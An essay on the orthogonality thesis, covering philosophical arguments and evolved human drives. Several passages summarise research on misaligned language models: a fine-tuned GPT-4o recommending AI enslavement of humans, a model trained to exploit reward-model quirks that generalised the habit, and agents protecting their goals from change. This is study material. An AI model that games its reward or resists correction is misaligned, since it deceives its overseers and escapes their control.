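This may be because children who skip school learn less and so do worse on the tests, or because they don't try hard on them. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* found that young people with lower estimated IQs were rearrested more often for serious crimes, and suggests that abler offenders may be better at avoiding arrest. That can't be the whole explanation if people with lower scores also report committing more crimes.

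Even if low ability causes crime, it may not do so by changing people's final goals. A burglar and an accountant may both want a nice car, but the accountant has a legal way to get one. Personality questionnaires are also limited as evidence about final goals, since two equally agreeable people can want entirely different things from life.

Even if intelligence and goals were correlated among humans, that would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds. Suppose that every fast car in a town is red because one garage sells them all and paints them red. Someone could still build a fast blue car, but the garage's next fast car will probably be red. Human minds likewise have a common origin, and Bostrom thinks they form a small cluster in the space of possible minds. A correlation among humans is therefore some guide to future humans, and perhaps to machines copied from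 them, but a poor guide to machines built in another way.

The same caution applies when researchers find no correlation. The results for agreeableness suggest that, within the human range, extra ability does not by itself make people kinder. But these results, like the weak link between ability and power, provide little evidence about the effects of much larger differences in intelligence.

### Giving a machine new aims

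Researchers can change a machine's training and see whether its abilities and aims change together. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, a user asked for help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw.

The researchers then asked the retrained model questions that had nothing to do with code. Some of its answers recommended that AI systems enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were like this, while the original model gave none. The retrained model could still write programs and hold a coherent conversation. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough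 to cause it. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered too.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave a model an unusual aim, which was to get high ratings from the automated judges that developers use in training. The model learned from invented documents that these judges had certain quirks, such as giving recipes higher ratings if they included chocolate, and the researchers rewarded it for exploiting most of them. It then also exploited quirks it had not been rewarded for exploiting. This looks more like pursuing a goal than repeating a habit, because the model used what it had read to find new ways of getting high ratings.

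Both experiments show that a capable model's abilities do not determine its aims, at least at these models' level of intelligence. They support the claim that people can build machines with similar abilities and different aims, although the researchers tried only a few aims.

It is less clear that either model acquired a new final goal. Most of the retrained GPT-4o's answers were still harmless, which would be odd if it had a consistent goal of hurting people, unless it was hiding that goal. It may instead have been imitating the sort of character who would write insecure code without warning anyone. Both results are also compatible with the view that goals converge only at levels of intelligence far above ours.

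The GPT-4o experiment also suggests that it may be hard to change one aim without changing others. The researchers trained the model only on code, but its answers about people changed too. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about how goals relate to intelligence, not to each other. But it could make a sand-counter harder to build from a language model, because training the model to care about sand might also change much of its other behavior.

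## Arguments that greater intelligence changes an agent's goals

Suppose someone built the sand-counter, and it kept learning until it was far more intelligent than any human. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could keep counting. Several philosophers and AI researchers think it would probably stop, but they disagree about what would change its goal and what it would want instead.

### Seeing what is worth wanting

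Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes or wants. If they are right, a very intelligent agent might notice that counting sand is pointless. This argument has three premises:

1. Some things are worth wanting and others aren't, whatever an agent happens to want.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which are which.
3. Any agent that knew this would want the things that are worth wanting.

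The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of these three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute every one of them. If the first premise were 70% likely, and each of the others were 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true would be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

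Derek Parfit's example of Future-Tuesday-Indifference is a good test case. It describes a man who cares in the ordinary way about how pleasant or painful his future will be, except that he doesn't care at all about future Tuesdays. If he has to choose between an agonising operation on Tuesday and a slightly painful one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He knows that it will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

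Most people find his indifference absurd, which gives some support to the first premise. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational, as Parfit thinks, but still intelligent. He could be superb at predicting and planning and lack only sensitivity to certain reasons. Bostrom likewise argues that even if moral facts would move anyone who fully understood them, a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

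The man's indifference does make planning harder. On Tuesday morning he will want to cancel and wait for the milder operation, so on Sunday he has to find a way to stop himself, as the student did when she gave away her party ticket. An intelligent agent has a reason to remove this conflict, but the man could do so either by starting to care about Tuesdays in advance or by ceasing to mind pain on Tuesdays. By the standards he has on Sunday, the second is preferable, so better planning would make his desires even stranger.

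A moral realist might argue that a machine able to outwit humanity would have to understand mathematics, physics and much philosophy, and that it would be odd if moral truths were the only ones it missed. However, an agent has more trouble noticing mistakes about what is worth wanting than noticing its other mistakes. If an agent that wants to count grains of sand gets its arithmetic wrong, its total will be wrong, and it cares about the total. But if it is wrong to care about sand, that mistake doesn't harm anything the agent cares about. Further thought might make its values more consistent, but many different sets of values are consistent.

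People learned abstract mathematics that was of no use to their ancestors, so perhaps an agent could similarly discover moral truths. That would support the second premise but not the third, which Hume would have rejected.

Even if all three premises are true, people might not like the result. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion in *Superintelligence* (2014) of what would happen if pleasure were the only thing of value. A machine that acted on this truth might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

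### Reflecting on one's goals

People sometimes think about their goals and change them, and a more intelligent machine might be expected to do this too. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this point against a common argument for the danger of AI, which they set out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
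2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

Some critics of the argument that a superintelligent machine could escape human control and have any goal think its two premises are both true only if "intelligence" changes meaning between them. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. But only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, can go with any goal. The mistake would be like arguing that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark, where "light" first refers to weight and then to color.

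Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

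Their examples don't show that intelligence makes agents replace their final goals. The general who gives up a battle has changed an instrumental goal but still wants to win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game, but the adult presumably never wanted to win for its own sake.

Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would have to judge any other goal by the one it already has, because it has no other standard. A paperclip maker considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal. An agent will do more in future to achieve its present goals if it still has them, so it has a reason to protect them from change. Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity".

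Sometimes, though, an agent's existing goals give it a reason to change them. Häggström imagines a powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a weaker machine, which makes paperclips, rewrites itself to care about ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the powerful machine will build and look after a heap of paperclips the size of a mountain. The paperclip maker agrees because that way there will be more paperclips. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, or save memory by deleting a goal it will probably never have occasion to act on.

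Häggström says the improved AlphaGo could consider the claim that some things are more important than Go without accepting it, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. Greater intelligence should make it less likely to believe something false. If "important" means "important to the machine", and the machine cares only about Go, the claim is false. If "important" has to do with suffering, the machine can agree that killing people causes suffering and still not care about suffering.

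A machine would have to care about what is important only if some truths on that subject could motivate any agent that understood them, as realists think. Müller and Cannon's argument therefore depends on something like the realists' premises. Häggström admits that his own reply fails if those premises are true, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal such as making paperclips.

His reply also works best for an agent with one clear goal. A banker deciding whether to leave her job can weigh her love of music, her children's needs and her pride in her work, and thinking about them may permanently change how much each matters to her. An agent with many vague goals could change a lot this way. But Häggström suspects that people's goals are flexible partly because people are confused about what they want. If so, greater intelligence might clear up the confusion and make their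 goals more stable.

### When the thing wanted doesn't exist

Learning about the world can change a goal even if the agent never asks whether the goal is a good one. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor builds on this in her "obliqueness thesis". The name continues Bostrom's comparison with a graph. Goals and intelligence would be at right angles if they were independent, and would follow a diagonal if all goals converged on one as intelligence increased. Taylor thinks the relationship is between these two, so that goals change with intelligence but don't all end up the same.

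She reasons that agents have to express their goals in terms of things they believe exist. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to keep a certain statue perfectly still. It believes, as medieval astronomers did, that the Earth doesn't move, so it bolts the statue to the floor.

Then the agent learns that the Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second. To keep the statue still relative to the Sun, the agent would have to launch it backwards along the Earth's orbit at that speed, and then stop it falling into the Sun. But the Sun is itself moving at about 370 kilometres a second relative to the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Finally, the agent learns from modern physics that things are only at rest relative to something else.

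A less intelligent agent could have gone on guarding the bolts forever, but this one now has at least three possible goals, which call for completely different actions. Its old goal doesn't determine which it should choose, because that goal never distinguished between them. The agent might choose the one that is simplest to state or closest to what it was already doing, or it might conclude that its goal is impossible and want nothing.

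This is a problem for the strong form of Yudkowsky's thesis, that the only difficulty with any goal is achieving it. A defender could reply that the statue is no exception to this, because absolute rest was always impossible. But an agent can comfortably have this goal only if it is ignorant, so this goal at least isn't independent of intelligence.

It is doubtful that many goals are like this. A mother who learns that her daughter is made of atoms still knows whom to love. The sand-counter could learn all about quartz and still recognise a grain of sand, though it might have to make small adjustments, such as deciding whether a grain that cracks in half counts as one or two. Taylor's argument is strongest for goals that depend on a mistaken theory, and much weaker for goals about ordinary objects.

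Häggström compares these views by where an agent's goal could settle as it changes, an approach he credits to Armstrong. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the realist is right. There might instead be a limited number of places, in which case designers would need to start a machine with a goal that leads to an acceptable one.

### Competition between minds

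The British philosopher Nick Land also thinks there is only one such place, but for him it is intelligence itself. Most writers on AI treat self-preservation, gathering resources and becoming more capable as instrumental goals that almost any agent would have. Land thinks they are the only real purposes. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental ..." he writes, in a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He means that whatever creatures want for its own sake began as a means to something else and outgrew that role.

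*Of Machines and Monkeys* treats this account of where values come from as plausible, but argues that it doesn't settle what anyone should want. If nature has no higher purpose, people are free to choose any goal, including loving their neighbours.

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's idea as an argument about competition. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't make agents kind. But it argues that such a machine would be at a disadvantage against a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake. The paperclip maker would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more effective. The rival would not have these constraints, so it would tend to win in the end.

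Even a small burden could be decisive. Suppose the two machines start with equal resources, and the rival gains 1% on the paperclip maker in each round of competition. After 500 rounds, the rival will have about 145 times as much. If the burden were zero, they would stay equal.

The burden may well be close to zero, because an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. A paperclip maker that understood the competition could put everything into research and growth, and make paperclips only after it had won. Until then it would behave just like a rival that did value intelligence for its own sake, so competition could not favour either of them. The rival might even do worse, if it valued thinking so much that it spent resources on theory when it needed them for defence.

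*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* anticipates part of this objection. It accepts that a paperclip maker could do science as a means, but argues that its motives probably would not survive long reflection and many surprises. The way machines learn gives Land's side some further support. In a discussion of *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor gives the example of training a program to play Minecraft. Rewarding the program only for beating the game fails in practice, presumably because it almost never wins by chance and so has nothing to learn from. Rewarding it for exploring and finding resources makes it much more likely to win.

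So an agent that doesn't yet know what leads to what may, like a curious baby, need to value some means for their own sake. But the program's rewards are for exploring and finding resources, not for intelligence itself.

Competition doesn't always favour intelligence either. A commenter on the 2026 essay points out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggests that if copying were easy, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few brilliant ones. One reply is that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

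Another objection is that a machine with a trivial goal might defeat all its rivals before the burden of that goal had much effect, leaving nothing to select against it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the central issue and answers that the winner would still need great intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. That is probably true, but needing intelligence for these tasks doesn't give the winner a reason to value it for its own sake.

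### Telling what is relevant

An agent also needs some way to decide what to think about. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this makes intelligence inseparable from values. If the sand-counter wants to take a ferry to Boracay, it needs to consider the weather but not the crew's favourite songs. It can't work out what is relevant by checking every fact, because there is no end to the facts. Philosophers call this the frame problem, though the name originally referred to the narrower logical problem of stating everything an action leaves unchanged.

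Searching through possible plans is just as hopeless. Heylighen uses chess as a simple example. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are $30^{60}$ possible sequences, or about 4 followed by 88 zeros, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities than chess.

According to Heylighen, living things cope because their values direct their attention. For example, eyesight picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Language models cope by learning from human writing which words would plausibly come next, so they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models. He says there is zero probability that such a model would suggest using human flesh as a raw material if someone asked it to design a paperclip factory.

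The frame problem seems to rule out an intelligent agent with no values at all, because such an agent would have no reason to attend to the weather rather than the songs. But the argument so far doesn't rule out an agent with odd goals. The sand-counter has a reason to attend to the weather, since a storm could keep it from the beach.

Heylighen could reply that a final goal isn't enough guidance. A beginner who wants to checkmate an opponent still doesn't know which of thirty moves to consider. Good players also have a sense of which positions are promising, and outside chess a similar sense may depend on many values built up over a long time.

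An agent can learn to judge which options are promising even when its goal is very odd. In a variant called losing chess, players must capture whenever they can, and the first to lose all their pieces wins. The forced captures leave fewer possible sequences of moves than in ordinary chess, but still far too many to check one by one. Computers play it very well using much the same methods as in ordinary chess, but they evaluate positions differently because the goal is different.

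Chess has fixed rules, and a program can practise it millions of times, but in the wider world a machine might have to learn from people what is relevant, as language models do. Much of what it learned would be useful for any goal, such as the knowledge that storms sink ferries. Heylighen uses "values" to mean any systematic preferences, including judgements about both what deserves attention and what is worth wanting. But a machine could learn from people what deserves attention without wanting what they want.

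Separating a language model's intelligence from its goals may be hard, but it is possible. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it kept its abilities, but some of its answers recommended enslaving humans. This makes it hard to believe that the probability of a capable model having harmful goals is zero.

Heylighen also argues that no machine could remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips, because the obstacles include termites, rust, sunspots and much else, and every solution would create new problems. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but lets in rust. This is a good argument against a perfect planner such as AIXI, but an agent can be effective without being perfect, just as factories make plenty of paperclips even though their managers can't list everything that might go wrong.

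His argument is more convincing as a prediction. If the easiest way to give a machine a sense of relevance is to train it on human writing, the first highly intelligent machines will probably know a great deal about human values and may have absorbed many of them.

### What more capable models prefer

If greater intelligence changes goals, today's AI models might show signs of it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then checked whether they could explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a number and assuming the model preferred the higher one. No set of numbers could explain the choices of a model that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

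More capable models made more consistent choices. This supports the idea that intelligence affects how well an agent's preferences fit together, but it doesn't show that intelligence affects what the agent wants, because an agent that only wanted to count grains of sand could be perfectly consistent. The more capable models' preferences were also more alike, and this apparent convergence is closer to what a moral realist would expect.

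Mazeika and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that developers train their models on much the same text. Two students who learn the same textbook thoroughly will agree more than two who only skimmed it. Developers also train their models in similar ways to be helpful and harmless, which would make the models' preferences more alike.

It is also unclear how far such choices reveal stable preferences. A model that must choose one of two outcomes will seem to have a preference even if it has none. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that leading models' preferences could change considerably with how the researchers presented the question.

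Heylighen cites research suggesting that language models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. This gives some support to the realist's claim that intelligent agents can learn what is right, although the models may be learning only what people say is right. It gives less support to the claim that knowing what is right would motivate agents to do it, since a con artist may understand why people ought to keep their promises and still break his own.

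A stronger test would compare models trained on very different texts. If a model trained only on the texts of a society that admired cruelty came to prefer kindness as it became more capable, shared training data could not explain the change.

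## How natural selection produces drives, and what intelligence can do with them

Someone gave the sand-counter its goal, but nobody chose people's most basic wants. Natural selection has produced animals that want food, warmth, sex and safety, rather than animals that want to pass on their genes.

### Why no animal is born wanting fitness

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe living things as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation, such as the eye or shivering, is an inherited feature that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. An animal executes an adaptation when it does what the adaptation makes it do, whether or not this still helps it reproduce.

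Suppose some mice take shelter from the cold a little sooner than others, and they inherit the difference. In hard winters the early shelterers leave more offspring, many of which also shelter early. After enough winters, nearly all the mice do so. Each mouse only had to find the cold unpleasant and act on the feeling, without connecting shelter with having descendants. Because this selection happened in the past, a mouse that lives beside a hot pipe still has reactions that suited its ancestors.

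In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They think we should ask what makes salt taste good to people, and how well that taste would have served them when salt was harder to get. Asking how Susan is increasing her fitness is, in their view, a mistake, which they attribute to our habit of explaining things by their purposes. People have goals, and selection behaves a little as if it had one, so it is easy to assume that the two goals are the same.

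A defender of the view they criticise could say that a chess program is trying to win even though it only follows instructions. But the program looks for a new way to win when its opponent does something unexpected, and human taste doesn't adjust in a similar way. If it did, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

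### What a brain would have to know

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of Domain Specificity*, argue that no brain could learn from experience what increases its fitness. An animal that could do so might do better than one with fixed tastes, but learning by trial and error requires some sign of error, and no single sign goes with low fitness in every part of life. Sex with a brother reduces a woman's fitness, but so does refusing to help him when he badly needs it. A woman who learned only to avoid her brother, or only to stay close to him, would get one of these wrong.

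The effects on fitness also appear too late for anyone to learn from them. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when

$$C < rB$$

Here C is the fitness the helper loses, B is the fitness the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related (½ for full siblings). If a girl would lose 10 units of fitness by helping her brother, the rule says she should help only if he would gain more than 20. But selection also favours a brother who presses her to help whenever he would gain more than 5, and a mother who urges her to help whenever he would gain more than 10. The girl can't tell from anything she sees afterwards whether she helped too much, and the people best placed to teach her have evolved to give her the wrong advice. Selection can still produce roughly the right behaviour, because it depends on what happened to huge numbers of people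 over thousands of generations.

Tooby and Cosmides say that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This seems too strong, since someone who has studied genetics could try to have as many descendants as possible, though nobody had studied genetics while the human brain was evolving.

Cosmides and Tooby also conclude, more controversially, that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms. A single general learning system might be enough if it came with several built-in signals, such as pain, sweetness and disgust. On either view, an animal needs some of these signals before it can learn what to do.

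### Stand-ins for selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell called such built-in signals "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection and act before it does. Natural selection removes animals that eat poison, because the poison kills them. In an example from Heylighen, an animal that tastes the bitterness of a poisonous berry spits it out and survives.

Campbell (1997), in *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity*, thought that trial-and-error learning and evolution both work by blind variation and selective retention. For example, a rat in a new cage tries one thing after another without knowing what will work, and repeats whatever brought it food. Pleasure and pain therefore select behaviors within one lifetime, roughly as survival and death select traits over many generations.

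Campbell arranged these selectors in a hierarchy. In Heylighen's example, pain makes a man pull back from a thorn bush. If he sees the bush in time and imagines the pain, he can walk round it. He can reject the bad step before taking it, but he still relies on the older pain signal to judge that the step is bad. On this account, planning began as another substitute for natural selection.

According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, a higher selector can also select among lower ones. So Campbell's account allows thought to overrule a taste or a fear as well as serve it.

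These signals can be wrong, as when a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous. Heylighen says that selection weeds out organisms that systematically make such mistakes. It does eventually, but this can take a very long time.

### The taste for sugar

For most of human history, the sweetest things people could find were ripe fruit and honey. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Kanazawa explains that people who liked sweet and fatty food got more calories, so they lived longer and had more children.

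Such tastes closely follow an animal's ancestry. Cats' ancestors ate almost nothing but meat, and cats have a broken copy of a gene that other mammals need to taste sweetness, so making a cat more intelligent would not make it fonder of sweet food.

Natural selection spreads a taste slowly. Suppose 1% of people have a gene that makes them like sweet food more, and they leave 1% more surviving children than people without it. In the simplest model, the ratio of people with the gene to people without it rises by 1% each generation. The gene would take about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, to spread from 1% of the population to 99%.

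Sugar has been cheap for perhaps eight generations. According to the anthropologist Sidney Mintz, it supplied nearly a fifth of the calories in the English diet by 1900. If 1% of people had carried a gene for disliking sugar when sugar became cheap, and the gene had given them a 1% reproductive advantage per generation, only about 1.08% of people would carry it now. People therefore still like sugar, although eating it now often leads to bad teeth and diabetes.

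Learning all this doesn't make a doughnut taste worse. A nutritionist may eat fewer doughnuts than her neighbours, but she probably enjoys them just as much.

### The argument that drives fix an agent's goals

The nutritionist's case suggests a general argument that intelligence leaves goals alone:

1. Some parts of the brain mark outcomes as good or bad without any reasoning.
2. Learning and planning work out how to reach the outcomes marked good and avoid the ones marked bad.
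3. Getting better at learning and planning doesn't change the marks.
4. Therefore, greater intelligence makes an animal better at serving the same ends.

An experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013 illustrates the first two steps. They taught rats to expect a squirt of revoltingly salty water when a certain lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies react as if dangerously short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the water while they needed salt. The state of their bodies had changed what they wanted, and they used what they already knew about the lever to pursue it.

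The argument is weaker for an animal with many drives. Heylighen points out that vicarious selectors don't add up to a single score, and that the brain has to settle conflicts between them. A man who is hungry, tired and lonely may have no fixed rate at which he would exchange a meal for an hour with a friend. If he thinks carefully about his evening, he may choose differently than he would have on impulse. His drives would rate the options the same way in either case, but his intelligence would affect which of those ratings he acts on.

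The third step is also doubtful if planning can change the marks themselves, as it does when someone takes a drug to reduce their appetite. And the argument assumes that everything people want for its own sake derives from something an innate system could mark. Wanting sweetness and avoiding pain are easy to trace to such a system, but many people also care about justice, their football team or the survival of the Welsh language, which are harder to trace.

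### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that even these wants depend on innate drives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, he divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It makes up more than 90% of the human brain and starts out with no useful knowledge. The "steering subsystem", mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts and reactions that genes largely determine.

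Suppose a girl eats her first slice of chocolate cake. Her steering subsystem responds to the sugar, and her learning subsystem learns what came just before, such as the sight of the cake and the idea of opening the tin. After a few slices, the thought of the tin leads circuits in her learning subsystem to predict the sweet taste. The steering subsystem responds favorably to that prediction, so she keeps thinking about the tin and gets up to fetch it. Her plan is entirely learned, but it appeals to her because of an innate response to sugar.

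Byrnes holds that all human motivation, including kindness, is ultimately grounded in steering mechanisms, according to a summary of his 2026 revision in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* welcomes his division. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific "cost functions" into the brain, signals that measure how badly a learning system is doing, and that these might train different parts of the cortex.

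Some of the best evidence for an innate steering system comes from newborns. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner found that they relax and suck when they taste something sweet and grimace at something bitter. Babies born without a cortex did the same, so the reaction doesn't depend on it. Recent atlases of the mouse brain also show that the hypothalamus and brainstem have a disproportionate share of the brain's thousands of cell types. We would expect this if those regions contained many special-purpose circuits, while the cortex repeated a few general ones.

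Other findings make the boundary less clear. Cory Root and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice have an innate aversion to a fox odour and an innate attraction to certain other smells, and that silencing part of the amygdala disrupted both. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning part, but it is evidently involved in unlearned reactions. The cortex isn't completely uniform at the start either. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the hearing areas, those areas learned to process images, which supports Byrnes. But their maps of the visual world were less orderly than normal, which suggests that each area has some built-in structure of its own.

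Fish and lizards have versions of both of Byrnes's parts, and both parts have kept evolving, so the human brain is not an ancient reptile brain with a modern one on top. His division could still hold, because it depends on what each part does and not on its age. The independence argument requires only that some marks don't come from reasoning, which is well supported even if the two parts overlap.

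### What genes cannot specify

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly specify most of what people value. He assumes, like Byrnes, that people learn most of their concepts from scratch. A gene can help build a receptor for sugar, because sugar is the same molecule everywhere. But each person's idea of justice develops through experience, in patterns of connections that differ from brain to brain. Genes that take effect before birth cannot specify where in the brain that idea will form, so they cannot attach a reward to it.

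Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into shard theory. They imagine a baby who gets juice in his mouth by chance. The sugar triggers an innate reward, which strengthens whatever the baby was thinking and doing just before. He becomes more likely to reach for juice when he sees it, and later to crawl into the next room to get some. Turner and Pope call each learned influence on decisions a shard. An adult has many shards, formed in different situations, and they can push him toward the same action or toward different ones, depending on what he is thinking about.

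On this theory, the baby comes to want juice, not reward. Rewards shape what people care about without becoming the only thing they care about. That would explain why most people don't want to spend their lives in a machine that stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains, even if they believe it would work.

Learning can turn an innate dislike into a liking. Chilli causes a burning pain, and young children normally reject it. The psychologist Paul Rozin studied a Mexican village where children came to like it by eating with adults who liked it. The village's pigs and dogs ate chilli in scraps every day but didn't come to prefer it, which suggests that human company matters, not just repeated exposure.

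But genes can sometimes get round Turner's obstacle by using a crude cue. The biologist Lars Wilsson found that beavers would pile branches over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water. A beaver that finds that sound intolerable and covers whatever makes it can build a dam without an innate concept of one. Newly hatched chicks follow the first large moving thing they see, usually their mother, and soon learn to recognise it. Human babies prefer to look at face-like patterns within hours of birth, and this attraction could in time become love for particular people.

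Byrnes and Turner therefore agree that genes supply simple signals and that learning builds complicated wants from them. They differ more in emphasis. Byrnes stresses that learned wants continue to depend on drives, while Turner stresses how far those wants can depart from them. If someone's love of justice would last even after it stopped bringing approval, pride or relief, it would have become independent of drives. Otherwise, it would still depend on them. This is hard to test, because nobody can remove a person's pride and leave everything else unchanged.

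In either case, the independence argument needs revising. Intelligence may not change the taste for sugar, but it affects which concepts a person can form, and people can't value something they can't conceive of. Nobody could care about the survival of a language without understanding that languages die out. However, many equally intelligent people understand this and don't care, so intelligence makes such a goal possible without determining who will have it.

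### Short and long leashes

Stanovich, whose work on intelligence tests showed that able people can reason badly, also describes how closely goals are tied to genes. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he compares genes to engineers who control a vehicle on Mars. A radio signal takes several minutes to reach the vehicle, so the engineers can't steer it away from a crater in time. They have to give it general aims and let it work out the details. Genes likewise build a brain long before it meets any particular problem, so in a changeable world a brain with general aims and some intelligence may do better than one with fixed responses.

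Stanovich calls fixed responses short-leash goals. A worker bee that stings a bear usually dies, but her sting may save the hive and the genes she shares with it. Long-leash goals are general, such as staying healthy or being respected, and people pursue them with flexible reasoning. The two kinds usually agree. For example, jumping away from a snake protects both a person and their genes. They can conflict when circumstances change, and a person can then use reasoning to put their own interests ahead of spreading their genes.

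For example, a married man may feel strongly attracted to a colleague. In the distant past, acting on such an attraction may have given men more descendants. But if he loves his wife and would hate to lose her, he can decide that an affair isn't worth it. Stanovich thinks people should put their own goals ahead of spreading their genes in such cases, and that human rationality makes this possible.

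He adds that flexible goals don't always serve the person either. People adopt many of their aims from others without examining those aims, and an idea can spread like a chain letter, because it gets people to pass it on, even if it harms them. A young man who gives up his life for a cause has escaped the short leash, but he may not have served his own interests. Stanovich therefore wants people to examine the goals they got from their culture as critically as those they inherited genetically.

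This requires a standard for judging, which must come from other things the person wants. The married man has good reason to resist his attraction because he also loves his wife, and pair-bonding has its own evolutionary history. He has used his intelligence to see which of two wants, both partly natural, matters more to him, so it would be misleading to describe his choice as reason defeating nature.

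### What people do with their drives

The simplest use of intelligence is to satisfy a drive, without freeing us from it. Kanazawa writes that our ancestors, in a sense, didn't have to think about what was good to eat, because they could eat whatever tasted good. But finding it could take a lot of thought. In Mozambique, Yao honey-hunters look for wild bees' nests with the help of a small bird, the greater honeyguide, then use smoke to calm the bees. In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported that hunters who made a traditional trill and grunt had a 54% chance of finding a nest with a honeyguide's help, more than three times their chance with other sounds.

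People can also postpone satisfying a drive. In Walter Mischel's experiments at Stanford, young children could have one treat, such as a marshmallow, immediately or two if they waited. Many found it hard to wait while looking at the treats, but they managed much better if they thought about something else or imagined that the marshmallows were clouds. A child who does this can resist the immediate temptation, but she is still waiting in order to eat more marshmallows. People gain more freedom from a drive when they use the delay to decide whether they want the thing at all.

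A substitute can satisfy a drive without producing the result that made the drive useful to people's ancestors. Contraception, for example, lets people have sex without conceiving. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, 641 children drank a small can of either a sugary or an artificially sweetened drink every day for 18 months, without knowing which they had. Those given the sugar-free drink still got the sweetness they wanted, but gained about a kilogram less on average than the others.

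Restraint means leaving a drive unsatisfied for the sake of something else. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, botanists at the Institute of Plant Industry guarded a huge collection of edible seeds while the city starved. Several died of hunger rather than eat it, including Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after thousands of packets of rice. No gene could have specified a wish to preserve a seed collection, so a learned goal overrode one of the strongest drives. Byrnes could reply that loyalty and the respect of colleagues also matter to people because of innate social drives. Either way, Ivanov could resist his hunger even though he could not stop feeling it.

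People can change what they feel only by altering a drive. Semaglutide, a drug that imitates a gut hormone, reduces hunger and cravings. In a trial published in 2021 of 1,961 overweight adults, those who took it lost an average of 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those given a placebo. Surgeons can produce a similar change by rerouting the gut, which affects appetite as well as how much a person can eat.

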